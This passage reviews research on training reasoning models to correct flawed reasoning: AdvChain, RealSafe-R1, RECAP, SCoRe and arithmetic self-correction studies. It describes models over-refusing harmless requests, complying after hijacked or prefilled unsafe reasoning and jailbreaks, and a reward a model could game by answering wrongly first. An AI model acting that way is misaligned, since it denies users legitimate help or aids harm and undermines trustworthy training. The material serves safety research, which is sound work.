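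Zhu and colleagues did not run an equivalent test for hesitation, in which they would insert an unnecessary worry into a helpful trace and measure how often the model overcame it. Their evidence for that half of the method comes from ordinary harmless prompts, on which the model may have become less likely to hesitate rather than better at recovering from hesitation.

### RealSafe-R1 and the cost of refusing

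RealSafe-R1's training data had no constructed mistakes, yet its 7B model failed on only 22 of the 150 hijacked traces. This casts some doubt on the claim that models need such mistakes in training to withstand hijacking. AdvChain had fewer failures (14), but with so few cases the difference may be due to chance.

The two models differ far more on harmless requests. RealSafe-R1 refused 166 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, while AdvChain refused 45 and the original model 42. A model that refuses two thirds of harmless requests containing alarming words will probably also refuse after many hijacked traces, whether or not it has learned to correct mistakes. RealSafe-R1's robustness may therefore come largely from a general tendency to refuse. AdvChain achieved similar robustness with almost no increase in over-refusal, which is its strongest result.

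Zhang and colleagues suggest that RealSafe-R1 may refuse so much because its training data contain no harmless requests. In one of their examples, even the 32B model declines to say how best to "execute a risky plan".

RealSafe-R1's training data may also contain corrections that R1 made on its own. Zhang and colleagues kept any trace that ended in a clear refusal, without checking each step, so the data could include traces in which R1 considered helping and then decided against it. They do not report how many there were, but RealSafe-R1 might have learned some recovery from them.

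The results also depend on model size. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, the 7B version of RealSafe-R1 refused more safe XSTest prompts than any other size, and the rate fell to 35.6% at 8B. The larger models were also easier to attack. Under the PAIR jailbreak, the average StrongReject harmfulness score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.11 for the 7B model and 0.27 for the 32B model. AdvChain has no results above 7B, so its advantage in over-refusal might be much smaller for larger models.

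### Counting refusals by keyword

Zhu and colleagues counted refusals by searching answers for stock phrases. The weakness of this method is that harmful answers can contain those phrases too. An answer can apologise and then help, or help and then decline to go further. In their hijacking results for the original 7B model, 74.7% of answers counted as harmful and 35.3% as refusals. These add up to 110%, so at least 10% of answers counted as both.

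The search can also miss refusals phrased in unusual words. After hijacked traces, 14 of the AdvChain model's answers were counted as harmful and 111 as refusals, which leaves at least 25 counted as neither. Some of these may have been safe and useful alternatives, such as advice on preventing a crime, and others may have been refusals that the search missed.

On XSTest's safe prompts, counting refusals by keyword gives a rate twice Zhang and colleagues' rate of full refusals for the original 7B model, but 22 points below their rate for RealSafe-R1. RealSafe-R1 refuses far more than the original model by both methods. But AdvChain's increase of 1.2 points, or three prompts, is much smaller than the difference between the methods, so it is unclear whether over-refusal rose.

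### Whether the mistakes or the mix made the difference

Zhu and colleagues also varied the proportions of the two kinds of example while keeping the total at 1,000. More temptation-correction examples lowered the attack success rate, and more hesitation-correction examples lowered the refusal rate on harmless prompts. They conclude that each kind serves a different purpose. They give the exact rates only in a chart.

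But every temptation-correction example also pairs a harmful request with a refusal, and every hesitation-correction example also pairs a harmless request with a helpful answer. Changing the share of harmful requests in a dataset of idealised traces would probably produce the same trade-off. The ablation shows that the balance of requests matters, but it cannot show what the inserted mistakes contribute.

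The comparison with STAR-1 has the same weakness, because STAR-1's 1,000 examples are all harmful requests, while a fifth of AdvChain's are harmless. Wang and colleagues had already cut over-refusal by about nine points by training on harmless requests with ordinary helpful traces, without any inserted hesitation. The gap between STAR-1 and AdvChain on XSTest is larger, at 24 points, so harmless examples may not explain all of it. Zhu and colleagues could have settled this by training another model on the original traces for the same 800 harmful and 200 harmless requests, with the same learning rate, but they report no such test.

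This missing comparison matters less for the hijacking result, because increasing the number of harmless examples by a fifth would do little to teach a model to refuse after a pivot, and STAR-1's failure rate on the 7B model was almost six times AdvChain's. The higher learning rate might explain some of that gap, but the inserted corrections are the most likely main cause.

Evidence suggests that other changes to the data can improve resistance to ordinary jailbreaks by a similar amount. Shen and colleagues also began with STAR-1's 1,000 harmful requests, but they made the requests harder rather than adding mistakes to the reasoning. An attacking agent rewrote each request until DeepSeek-V3.2 complied. The same model then wrote a trace explaining what the request was hiding, how the disguise worked and how to recognise it, followed by a refusal. The resulting examples include an analysis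 of a failure, but the reasoning itself contains no mistake. The 7B distilled model trained on them had an average attack success rate of 6.7% across four benchmarks, compared with 46.9% for STAR-1 in the same tests. Better resistance to jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to correct its own reasoning.

### Effects on mathematics and coding

AdvChain cost the models little of their reasoning ability. The table gives the share of problems they solved in a single attempt.

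| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 92.8% | 51.3% | 37.6% |
| The same, after AdvChain | 93.4% | 49.3% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 97.0% | 71.4% | 53.0% |
| The same, after AdvChain | 96.2% | 69.5% | 52.4% |

Five of the six scores fell, by at most two points. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a two-point drop there is less than one problem. Zhu and colleagues do not report these scores for models trained on the other safety datasets, so it is unclear whether correction examples preserve reasoning better than idealised traces do.

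### Limits of a fixed set of mistakes

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the examples depend on the teacher model and may not cover every way that reasoning can become unsafe. They also tested only single exchanges, but an attacker may work gradually over several turns. They suggest that training should continue as new attacks appear.

The dependence on a teacher is the more basic problem, because even a good teacher may write mistakes that the trained model would never make. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-ReSET* that fixed traces from an expert model cover only a narrow part of the errors a model makes, and that these errors change during training. A set of 800 examples written before training cannot adapt to that change. For instance, if AdvChain trains a model to stop inventing innocent purposes, the model's remaining failures may come from something else, but the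 dataset will still supply corrections for the old mistake.

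## When inserted errors do not teach correction: multiplication and Sudoku

AdvChain's mistakes come from a teacher model. It is hard to test whether this matters in safety, because judges often disagree about which step of a trace went wrong. In arithmetic, a program can check every step. Wu and colleagues used arithmetic and Sudoku to test whether inserted errors can teach a model to correct its own errors. They posted the work in December 2025 and presented it at ICLR 2026, where AdvChain also appeared. They hoped to get self-correction without reinforcement learning, but mostly failed.

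### The training examples

Wu and colleagues used three small models: a 1.5B Qwen model specialised in mathematics, a 1B Gemma 3 model and a 1B Llama 3.2 model. The tasks were multiplying two four-digit numbers and solving a 4×4 Sudoku. For each task, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of each model. They trained the clean copy only on correct solutions. In the training data for the error-trained copy, 20% of the solutions contained one to four errors inserted at random places, each followed by an admission of the error and the correct step.

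The table shows one of their examples, 1234 × 5678.

| Step | Counts towards the loss |
|---|---|
| 1234 × 8 = 9872 | Yes |
| 1234 × 7 = 8638 | Yes |
| 1234 × 6 = 7404 | Yes |
| 1234 × 5 = 6170 | Yes |
| 9872 + 86380 = 106252 (inserted error) | No |
| "Ah! I made a mistake" | Yes |
| 9872 + 86380 = 96252 | Yes |
| 96252 + 740400 = 836652 | Yes |
| 836652 + 6170000 = 7006652 | Yes |

The error is a false carry in which the ten-thousands column adds up to 9 but is treated as 10. The loss excludes this step, as in Mao and colleagues' method.

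To make the errors realistic, the researchers trained models on correct solutions, looked at the mistakes those models made, and wrote a program to imitate them. Half the errors it inserted into additions were carry mistakes, and the others changed a digit or two or shifted the result by a small amount. In Sudoku, half the inserted errors were invalid moves, and half filled a cell whose number the board did not yet determine.

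Wu and colleagues also tried having language models write the errors, but stopped because the models often pointed out the mistake while making it or made mistakes that looked unnatural. AdvChain gives its teacher model much the same task, though Wu and colleagues say that better prompts might help and that complicated reasoning may require errors written by models.

### Practised errors and natural ones

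On 1,000 new multiplication problems, the error-trained copies beat the clean copies by less than 5 points. Qwen's clean copy already solved 92% of the problems, which left little room for improvement, but inserted errors also barely helped Llama, whose clean copy solved 2%. In Sudoku, the gain was about 10 points for Qwen and Llama and zero for Gemma.

To test correction directly, Wu and colleagues cut off solutions just after the first error and had the error-trained copy continue. Some of the errors came from their program. The others were natural errors made by the clean copy of the same model, so they approximate the tested model's own mistakes.

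| Model and task | Measure | Inserted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sudoku | Recognised | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma, multiplication | Recognised | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, multiplication | Recognised | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen, multiplication | Corrected | 99% | 40% |

Sampling with more randomness did not close the gap, and giving the correction more weight in training made little difference to Qwen in multiplication.

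The 8% figure also suggests that Qwen improved at Sudoku partly by learning to make fewer errors. A model that recognises 8% of its errors can rescue at most 8% of its failed solutions, which is less than the 10 points Qwen gained. This assumes that Qwen notices its own errors no more often than those made by its clean copy.

### Why matching the errors was not enough

In multiplication, the program could reproduce nearly all of the models' natural first mistakes. Wu and colleagues tested this to see whether the inserted errors had failed to teach correction because they were the wrong kinds of error. They collected 100 faulty solutions from each clean copy, went back to the point just before the first mistake and had the program generate 10,000 wrong versions of the next step. At least one version matched the natural error exactly in 95.3% of cases for Qwen, 99.0% for Gemma and 96.0% for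 Llama.

Ten thousand tries is a lenient test, since an error that the program produces only once in 5,000 tries would probably turn up. By a stricter measure, the program gave the exact natural error a probability above 15% in 70% of Qwen's cases and 30% of Gemma's. The practised errors therefore looked a lot like the natural ones, but Gemma still missed four out of five natural errors.

The program inserted errors at random places rather than where the model naturally makes them, so it mostly spoiled steps that the model would have got right. This probably explains the gap, because a model can notice a wrong total when its own calculation gives a different one. Where a natural error occurs, the model's own calculation gives the same wrong total, so it finds no discrepancy. If a model tends to lose a carry in sums with three carries in a row, it may easily spot a lost carry elsewhere and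 still miss one there.

Wu and colleagues did not measure coverage in Sudoku, where Qwen's recognition fell furthest. Poorly chosen errors could still explain part of that result.

*Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes the same mismatch in models that fill in many tokens at once and then revise them, rather than writing from left to right. One such model was trained to repair random tokens, but its real errors had more structure. The paper proposes training on errors that the model generates itself.

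### Noticing an error without fixing it

In multiplication, Qwen recognised 78% of natural errors and corrected 40%, so it fixed only about half of those it noticed. In a quarter of its failures, it repeated the same wrong step. Wu and colleagues write that models that noticed an error without fixing it almost always repeated it, but by these figures Qwen did so in at most about 40% of such cases.

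They tentatively suggest that a model learns one circuit for calculating a step and another for checking it, but doesn't learn to use the result of the check to change the calculation. Admitting an error rules out one total without supplying another. When the model recalculates, it uses the same weights on nearly the same text, so the old answer is still the most likely.

They chose Sudoku partly because checking a move is much easier than finding one. For example, it's easy to see that a row contains two 3s. If models missed errors mainly because checking was difficult, they should have been better at recognizing errors in Sudoku than in multiplication, but Qwen was far worse.

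Other studies have separated the two abilities in different ways. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a simple classifier on models' activations to tell correct traces from incorrect ones. Given one of each, it ranked the correct trace higher about 95% of the time. The models themselves expressed nearly the same confidence in both, at 4.55 out of 5 for incorrect traces and 4.87 for correct ones. The researchers tried four ways of using the signal in the activations to repair the errors, and none worked.

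*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that GPT-3.5, now a very old model, detected 81.5% of its errors and corrected 26.8%. A Claude model detected only 10.1% but corrected 29.1%. A model can correct an error without detecting it by solving the problem again from scratch. The models corrected fewer errors when they were given their own guesses about where the error was.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, came closest to repeating Wu and colleagues' training with ordinary prose. They fine-tuned an 8B Llama model on answers that start off topic, include an admission of the mistake and return to the question, again leaving the off-topic part out of the loss. Then they pushed the model off topic by altering its activations as it wrote. Training on more of these examples made the model restart more often, but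 the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat. McKenzie and colleagues stress that they tried only one training recipe.

Another of their experiments suggests why natural errors are harder to fix. When a 70B Llama model restarted while the interference continued, the new attempt was better about half the time. When they gave the same model the off-topic text without the interference, about 95% of its restarts succeeded. An inserted error is like the second case because its cause is gone when the model tries again. A natural error comes from the model's weights, so its cause is still present on the next attempt.

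The evidence is mixed on whether models find it harder to fix errors than to notice them. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) concludes from tests on four open models that their main bottleneck is failing to notice errors as they write. But the same models solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when told where the error was.

### SCoRe's two attempts

Google DeepMind had found a similar mismatch a year earlier. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had a model solve a problem, told it there might be an error and asked for a second attempt. They first tried supervised fine-tuning on pairs of wrong and right answers from the original model. As training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old first attempts but worse at correcting its new ones.

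Fine-tuning also made the models change little in their second attempt, which was often a copy of the first. Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts removes the mismatch but not this tendency. A model can earn full reward by getting the first answer right and repeating it, so it doesn't have to learn to correct errors.

Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, deals with this in two stages. In the first, the model earns its reward for the second attempt, while a strong penalty keeps its first attempts close to the original model's. It therefore has to improve by revising. In the second stage both attempts earn rewards, $r_1$ and $r_2$, each 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the second attempt also earns a bonus of

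$$\alpha\,(r_2 - r_1).$$

With $\alpha = 2$, a wrong answer followed by a right one scores 3 in total, two right answers score 2, two wrong answers score 0, and a right answer followed by a wrong one scores −1. In principle, a model could score higher by deliberately getting the first answer wrong. That does not seem to have happened in mathematics, where first attempts improved.

The table compares SCoRe with the original models and with fine-tuning on paired answers. The last two columns give shares of all problems.

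| Test and training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, none | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| MATH, fine-tuning | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| HumanEval (coding), none | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| HumanEval (coding), fine-tuning | 56.1% | 54.3% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| HumanEval (coding), SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

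Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction in mathematics by 15.6 points, of which 14.4 came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. Even after SCoRe, the model corrected only about one in seven of its wrong answers. The coding result is better evidence of correction, because the share of problems that went from wrong to right nearly doubled.

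The mismatch is also clearest in coding. Fine-tuning raised the repair rate on a separate set of another model's faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, close to SCoRe's 60.6%. But when the fine-tuned model revised its own programs, it made them slightly worse on balance.

Reinforcement learning with inserted errors may not do much to teach models to correct their own. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) placed wrong answers in the conversation before each question, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply, and rewarded small models for answering correctly anyway. This raised accuracy after such errors by a relative 43% to 60% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. The improvement did not reliably carry over to repeated attempts at a problem where the mistakes were the model's own. Nam and colleagues point out that a model needs only the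 ability it already had to ignore a planted error, whereas a model that failed by itself may not know how to solve the problem.

### Where corrected mistakes did help

Wu and colleagues' negative result has limits. They used models that were tiny by current standards and did not train any with reinforcement learning for comparison. Other researchers have taught correction with artificial errors.

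Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on school mathematics problems generated by a program. A typical problem asks how many backpacks a school has, given a chain of relations between other quantities. The most common mistake is to start on a quantity before working out the ones it depends on. Ye and colleagues inserted these false starts into the training text, each followed by a "go back" token. With a 50% chance of an error at each step, accuracy on one set of the hardest problems rose from 78% to 94%. The total amount of training text was the same, so the models trained with errors saw fewer problems.

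Leaving the errors out of the loss made almost no difference. When a fifth of the steps had an inserted error, the trained models went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. The errors were spread over many wrong options, so the right step usually remained the most likely one. This may explain why Mao and colleagues saw a very different result in safety. Their flawed passages came from the model being trained, so it was already likely to produce them, and training on them made it even more likely to do so.

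The timing of the training mattered more. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned models trained only on correct solutions, using corrected mistakes and training only small matrices added to the weights. Average accuracy rose from 91.8% to 92.9% at best, and several settings lowered it. Training all the weights on as much text as the original training had used raised accuracy to 96.9%. They advise putting corrections into pretraining and strongly discourage leaving them to fine-tuning, the stage where most safety training happens.

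These models' own errors were also harder to detect. A classifier on their activations could tell with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to be computed, but it flagged only about 60% of the models' actual errors. Having the model back up and retry after each flag raised accuracy on hard problems only from 78% to about 80%.

Two features probably made Ye and colleagues' task easier than multiplication. The inserted errors were the kind the models mostly made, and a false start ended as soon as the model had named the wrong quantity, so it only had to pick another one rather than redo a sum. Even inserting a random later step from the same solution, which was sometimes not a mistake, raised average accuracy to 95.5% at a 10% error rate, though accuracy fell to 74.6% at a 50% rate. Some of the benefit may therefore come from learning not to skip ahead.

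In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into a model's internal state instead of its text. Their model solves a network of linked sums by repeatedly passing its state through the same layers. During training, they randomly changed some of the values the model had already computed. After training on networks of up to 32 quantities, the model solved nearly all networks with 128.

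Random errors were enough here, probably because the original equations stay available and each pass can recompute any value. The training also supplied the right value at every pass. The correction brought no significant gain with two layers per pass, but it worked with four. It also wasn't essential, since the best two-layer model trained without corrupted values solved 99.98% of the test problems, although the researchers picked that run from several.

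A more recent method corrects natural errors. *Learning from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) takes a model's failed attempt during reinforcement learning, cuts it off at the point of failure, and adds a diagnosis and a corrected continuation guided by one of the model's successful attempts. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, this method consistently outperformed plain GRPO over the same number of training steps.

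### Whether safety is an easier case

None of these experiments involved harmful requests, so any lesson for safety is an inference. Correction may be easier in safety, though. Each wrong sum needs a different correction, while a drift towards harmful help can often be corrected with a refusal, which varies little and which most models can already write, so a model that notices the danger has little left to work out. If Qwen had fixed every natural multiplication error it recognised, its correction rate would have been 78% instead of 40%.

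But an easy correction does not help if the model misses the error, as Qwen mostly did in Sudoku. Unsafe reasoning may be just as hard for a model to detect in its own output, because it probably invents innocent purposes for requests where those purposes seem plausible to it. Yong and Bach also found that such excuses lower the model's internal assessment of harm.

The optimistic argument fails for over-refusal, because the right correction is a helpful answer, and every request needs a different one. A model that realises it has misread a question about killing a Python process still has to give the right command. It usually can, because it would have given that command without the false alarm, so this is easier than redoing a calculation it cannot do. It is harder to know which doubts to dismiss. A model could learn to refuse whenever a doubt appears in its reasoning, which would fix many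 cases of harmful compliance but make over-refusal worse. To avoid both failures, it has to judge the request again, using the same judgement that went wrong the first time.

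## Starting reinforcement learning from flawed reasoning: RECAP

AdvChain trains a model to copy both the mistake and the correction from a teacher. RECAP (Robust Safety Alignment via Counter-Aligned Prefilling) also supplies the mistake, but the model has to find the correction itself. During reinforcement learning, some of its attempts start from flawed, or "counter-aligned", reasoning that leads away from the right answer. The model earns a high reward only if it reaches a good answer anyway.

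Peng and colleagues, from Meta, Georgia Tech and IBM, developed RECAP after finding that continuing reasoning begun by a less safe model lowered other models' safety scores by about 20 points. They first posted the paper in October 2025, and the results below come from a 2026 revision.

### Making the flawed openings

Each opening is flawed reasoning that moves towards helping with a harmful request or refusing a harmless one.

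For each harmful request, Peng and colleagues sampled five traces from the 7B distilled Qwen model, which often complies with such requests. They kept one that Llama Guard classified as unsafe or, if it classified all five as safe, the one with the lowest probability of being safe. They then cut the trace to its first 500 words. Because Llama Guard classified the trace before the cut, some of the shortened traces may end before the reasoning turns harmful.

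For harmless requests, they needed a model that refuses too much. They made one by fine-tuning the same 7B model on STAR-1's harmful requests, because excessive refusal is a known side effect of training on that dataset. They then gave this model harmless requests that look dangerous and used its reasoning as openings.

The training set has 5,000 prompts: 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that look dangerous and 3,000 mathematics problems. The model starts from a flawed opening on half of the harmful and harmless requests. It starts from scratch on the other four fifths of the prompts, including all the mathematics problems.

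The openings stay the same throughout training. Another model wrote them, so their errors are off-policy, but the model being trained writes everything that follows.

### Where the opening drops out of the objective

RECAP uses the reinforcement learning algorithm from *DAPO*. The model makes 16 attempts at each prompt, and if the prompt has an opening, all 16 continue from it. Leaving out the limits on how far a token's probability can move, training maximises

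$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{16} A_i \sum_{t=t_0}^{|o_i|} \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid x, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid x, o_{i,<t})}\right].$$

Here $o_i$ is the full text of attempt $i$, including any opening, and $A_i$ is its advantage, calculated from the group's rewards as in GRPO. The fraction is a token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. $N$ is the number of tokens the model wrote across all the attempts.

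The sum excludes the opening by starting at position $t_0$. If the prompt has no opening, $t_0 = 1$ and the sum covers every token. If the opening is $\ell$ tokens long, $t_0 = \ell + 1$, so the sum begins with the first token the model wrote itself. The opening still affects the result as context, because it is part of $o_{i,<t}$. Training can therefore make a recovery more probable after a flawed opening without teaching the model to write such openings. Mao and colleagues take the same precaution with flawed reasoning, but AdvChain does not.

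The reward depends only on the request and the final answer. For harmful requests, it is a continuous score from Granite Guardian, IBM's guard model. For harmless requests, a Llama model gives 0 for a refusal, 0.5 for an unclear case and 1 for a helpful answer. A mathematics answer receives a reward if it is correct.

### One group of attempts

In the earlier example, a user asks how to secretly read a neighbour's email. Suppose the reasoning opens with the conclusion that the neighbour may be ill and that the user is trying to help. The table shows four continuations of that opening, with invented rewards.

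| What the model writes after the opening | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points out immediately that the user never mentioned an illness | Refuses | 0.9 | +1.13 |
| Compares ways into the account, then realises that the excuse is made up | Refuses | 0.8 | +0.85 |
| Accepts the excuse but decides to add a warning | Explains a method, with a disclaimer | 0.2 | −0.85 |
| Accepts the excuse | Explains a method | 0.1 | −1.13 |

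The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.35. The update makes the tokens in the two refusing attempts more probable and those in the two complying attempts less probable. All four attempts share the same opening, so the difference in reward comes only from what the model wrote afterwards. Over many such groups, the model becomes more likely to question an excuse that is already in its reasoning.

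Every token in an attempt shares one advantage, so when the model compares ways to get into the account and refuses only late in the attempt, the update reinforces the comparison as well as the refusal.

Without the flawed opening, a partly trained model might refuse this request every time. Every reward would then be high, and the algorithm would discard the group of responses. Qi and colleagues had noted a similar loss of practice in chat models. The opening makes the model fail some of the time again, which restores the training signal.

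The method depends on some attempts being better than others. Before any training, the 8B distilled Llama model reached a safe answer after 45% of the 1.5B model's openings, so groups with both safe and harmful answers were probably common. A continuous reward also allows some learning when every attempt fails. If four harmful answers score 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.03, the last one gets an advantage of 1.73. That could lead the model towards safer answers, but it could also amplify small errors in the guard model's scores.

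### Results compared with ordinary training

Peng and colleagues trained the 8B distilled Llama model and the 14B distilled Qwen model. For each, they also trained a control model with the same prompts, rewards and algorithm but no flawed openings. The first four rows of the table give safety scores, and the last two give the share of harmless requests that received a helpful answer. Higher is better in every row, and the scores are averages over three runs. In the prefilled version of StrongReject, the model being tested continues from openings written by the 1.5B distilled model.

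| Test | 8B, before training | 8B, control | 8B, RECAP | 14B, control | 14B, RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 57.83 | 96.81 | 99.68 | 99.04 | 99.04 |
| StrongReject, prefilled | 45.05 | 79.23 | 98.70 | 80.51 | 98.08 |
| WildJailbreak | 24.40 | 72.90 | 88.75 | 77.60 | 91.65 |
| Fortress | 60.83 | 68.86 | 86.84 | 67.85 | 80.17 |
| XSTest, safe prompts | 90.40 | 78.00 | 91.87 | 96.80 | 96.80 |
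| Fortress, harmless prompts | 90.00 | 82.80 | 91.80 | 95.00 | 97.60 |

Plain StrongReject leaves almost no room for improvement. RECAP's advantage on the 8B model is about nine of the 313 prompts, and the two 14B models tie.

With RECAP, the 8B model scored 19 points higher than the control on the prefilled version. But the control had also gained 34 points without training on flawed openings, so ordinary reinforcement learning can evidently teach a good deal of recovery. Supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts raised the score only to 57.5%.

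The jailbreak results are more important because the tested model writes all its own reasoning, as it would in normal use. RECAP scored 12 to 18 points higher than the control on WildJailbreak and Fortress. Fine-tuning the 8B model on STAR-1 also beat the control, with 75.5% on WildJailbreak and 78.5% on Fortress, but was still well below RECAP.

The figures in the paper's abstract look somewhat larger because they are relative. Peng and colleagues report average improvements of 12.3% on direct harmful requests, 21.0% on jailbreaks and 7.8% on harmless requests. These are gains of about 10, 15 and 6 percentage points.

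The reduction in over-refusal is less certain than the gain in safety. It is large mainly because the 8B control answered only 78.0% of XSTest's safe prompts helpfully. When Peng and colleagues repeated the experiment with a pass-or-fail safety reward, the control scored 89.2% and RECAP 95.2%. In later experiments without mathematics problems, models trained without flawed openings scored 90% to 92%, about the same as RECAP. RECAP's advantage on jailbreaks was more consistent. On WildJailbreak, it led by 82.2% to 72.9% with the pass-or-fail reward and by 86.8% to 71.3% with plain GRPO.

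RECAP did not lower mathematics scores. The 8B model scored 83.6% on MATH-500 after RECAP and 82.2% after the control training. Peng and colleagues also compared RECAP with the reset token of Zhang, Chi and colleagues on the same 8B model. The reset model scored 67.5% on prefilled StrongReject and 74.0% on WildJailbreak, far below RECAP on both. It was trained without reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the token.

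### Practice in recovery or just harder examples

Peng and colleagues also tested the models at intervals during training. On WildJailbreak, the control was ahead at first, but its progress slowed while RECAP kept improving and eventually overtook it.

The grouping of attempts may explain this. As the control learned to refuse the training requests, more and more of its groups would have had uniformly high rewards, leaving it nothing to learn from them. RECAP's flawed openings kept some of those requests difficult. This explanation doesn't require the model to learn anything specific to recovery, since disguising the requests might also have kept them difficult. Shen and colleagues improved resistance to jailbreaks by disguising requests, although they used supervised fine-tuning. Running ordinary reinforcement learning on equally difficult requests, without flawed openings, would help to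 show whether the difficulty of the requests or practice at recovery made the difference.

### Varying the openings

In another set of experiments, Peng and colleagues varied the source, number and length of the openings. They trained the 8B model on the safety and over-refusal prompts alone and used openings only for harmful requests.

The content of the opening made the largest difference. This comparison used harmful requests from STAR-1, which includes a safe trace for each one, and the 1.5B distilled model generated unsafe traces for the same requests.

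| Openings used in training | StrongReject | StrongReject, prefilled | WildJailbreak | XSTest, safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 98.05 | 96.81 | 89.50 | 91.55 |
| None | 97.44 | 82.42 | 63.40 | 92.00 |
| Safe | 71.88 | 57.83 | 33.85 | 96.60 |

Training with safe openings worked far worse than training with none. Peng and colleagues explain that a model can earn a high reward by following a safe opening, so it never has to work out a refusal for itself. The untrained model scored 57.83% on StrongReject and 24.40% on WildJailbreak, so training with safe openings had taught it rather little. Many groups of responses in that training probably had uniformly high rewards, and the algorithm would have discarded them.

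This is close to the comparison that AdvChain lacked, because the requests and the training method stay the same and only the prefilled reasoning changes. Prefilling with sound reasoning has the opposite effect, which shows that the benefit comes from the flaws in the openings.

The next table shows the effect of changing the share of harmful requests with an opening, and then the length of the opening.

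| Setting | StrongReject, prefilled | WildJailbreak | Fortress | XSTest, safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No openings | 87.54 | 69.15 | 71.32 | 90.40 |
| 25% of harmful requests | 95.21 | 67.15 | 71.92 | 96.00 |
| 50% | 96.46 | 79.25 | 80.40 | 92.00 |
| 75% | 96.81 | 85.79 | 85.18 | 91.16 |
| 100% | 97.44 | 80.40 | 82.66 | 89.80 |
| 100 words | 92.97 | 73.85 | 79.77 | 92.40 |
| 300 words | 96.81 | 79.45 | 82.44 | 92.00 |
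| 500 words | 98.39 | 83.71 | 82.99 | 91.20 |
| 700 words | 97.12 | 80.55 | 86.45 | 86.80 |

The model was less safe on both jailbreak tests when every harmful request came with an opening than when 75% did. Peng and colleagues suggest that a model trained this way gets no practice in starting its own reasoning safely. Its score on the prefilled test kept rising, which fits this explanation because the model still practiced continuing from someone else's opening. Peng and colleagues chose 50% as the best compromise between safety and over-refusal, although 75% was safer on both jailbreak tests and scored less than a point lower on XSTest.

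Longer openings generally helped up to 500 words. At 700, safety scores fell on WildJailbreak and on prefilled StrongReject but rose on Fortress. Fortress has only 500 harmful prompts, so a difference of three or four points there could be chance. Over-refusal worsened more clearly, as helpful answers to XSTest's safe prompts fell by more than four points. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model relies too much on such a long opening.

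### Whether the models correct themselves

A higher safety score could mean that a model makes fewer mistakes or corrects more of them. To look for corrections, Peng and colleagues had GPT-4o check the 14B models' traces for self-reflection, such as revising an earlier claim or recognising that something already written was unsafe.

| Test | Control | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| StrongReject, prefilled | 59.7% | 83.4% |
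| WildJailbreak | 43.9% | 74.2% |

The WildJailbreak figures suggest that the habit carries over to reasoning the model writes from the start, but they do not count successful corrections. A model can express doubt in its reasoning and still give a harmful answer, as Yong and Bach's examples showed, and it may also reflect when nothing has gone wrong.

One of the paper's examples illustrates the difficulty. A Fortress prompt asks for 3D-printing files and uses circled letters to hide the fact that they are for a bump stock, a device that makes a rifle fire faster. The control decodes the letters and continues looking for designs. The RECAP model also decodes them, but then writes that providing such files could be illegal and moves towards refusing. Peng and colleagues present this as mid-trace self-correction. But the model's reasoning had not yet settled on helping, so it may simply have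 detected the danger once it had interpreted the request.

They also recorded where the first self-reflection occurred on prefilled StrongReject, counting only text the model wrote. It came in the first quarter of the new reasoning in 31.1% of cases, the second in 32.1%, the third in 24.8% and the last in 12.0%. The model is therefore not just reacting to the point where the supplied text ends, though the distances are short. The 14B RECAP model wrote about 200 tokens of reasoning per prompt on this test, so a quarter is only about 50 tokens, or a few sentences.

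There is less evidence for recovery from over-cautious reasoning. Peng and colleagues report no scores for harmless requests where the reasoning opens with a refusal. In an example they give, the user asks how to kill a Python process and the opening reads "I should refuse answering the question as it is unsafe". The control model refuses, while the RECAP model offers "alternative solutions", which are ordinary ways to stop the program, such as the task manager or Ctrl+C. The answer is useful, but in the printed parts of the trace the model never takes back the claim that the request is unsafe.

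### Other openings and overridden reasoning

The model can handle openings from a source it did not train on. In the main experiments, the training openings came from the 7B distilled Qwen model and the test openings from the 1.5B version. When the 1.5B model supplied both, the score on prefilled StrongReject was 96.8%, no higher than when the sources differed. This is only a modest test of transfer, because DeepSeek trained both models on R1's output and their mistakes are probably similar.

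In tests that repeatedly overrode the 8B model's reasoning, RECAP's safety score fell from 98.7% to 97.4%, while the control's fell from 79.2% to 69.7%.

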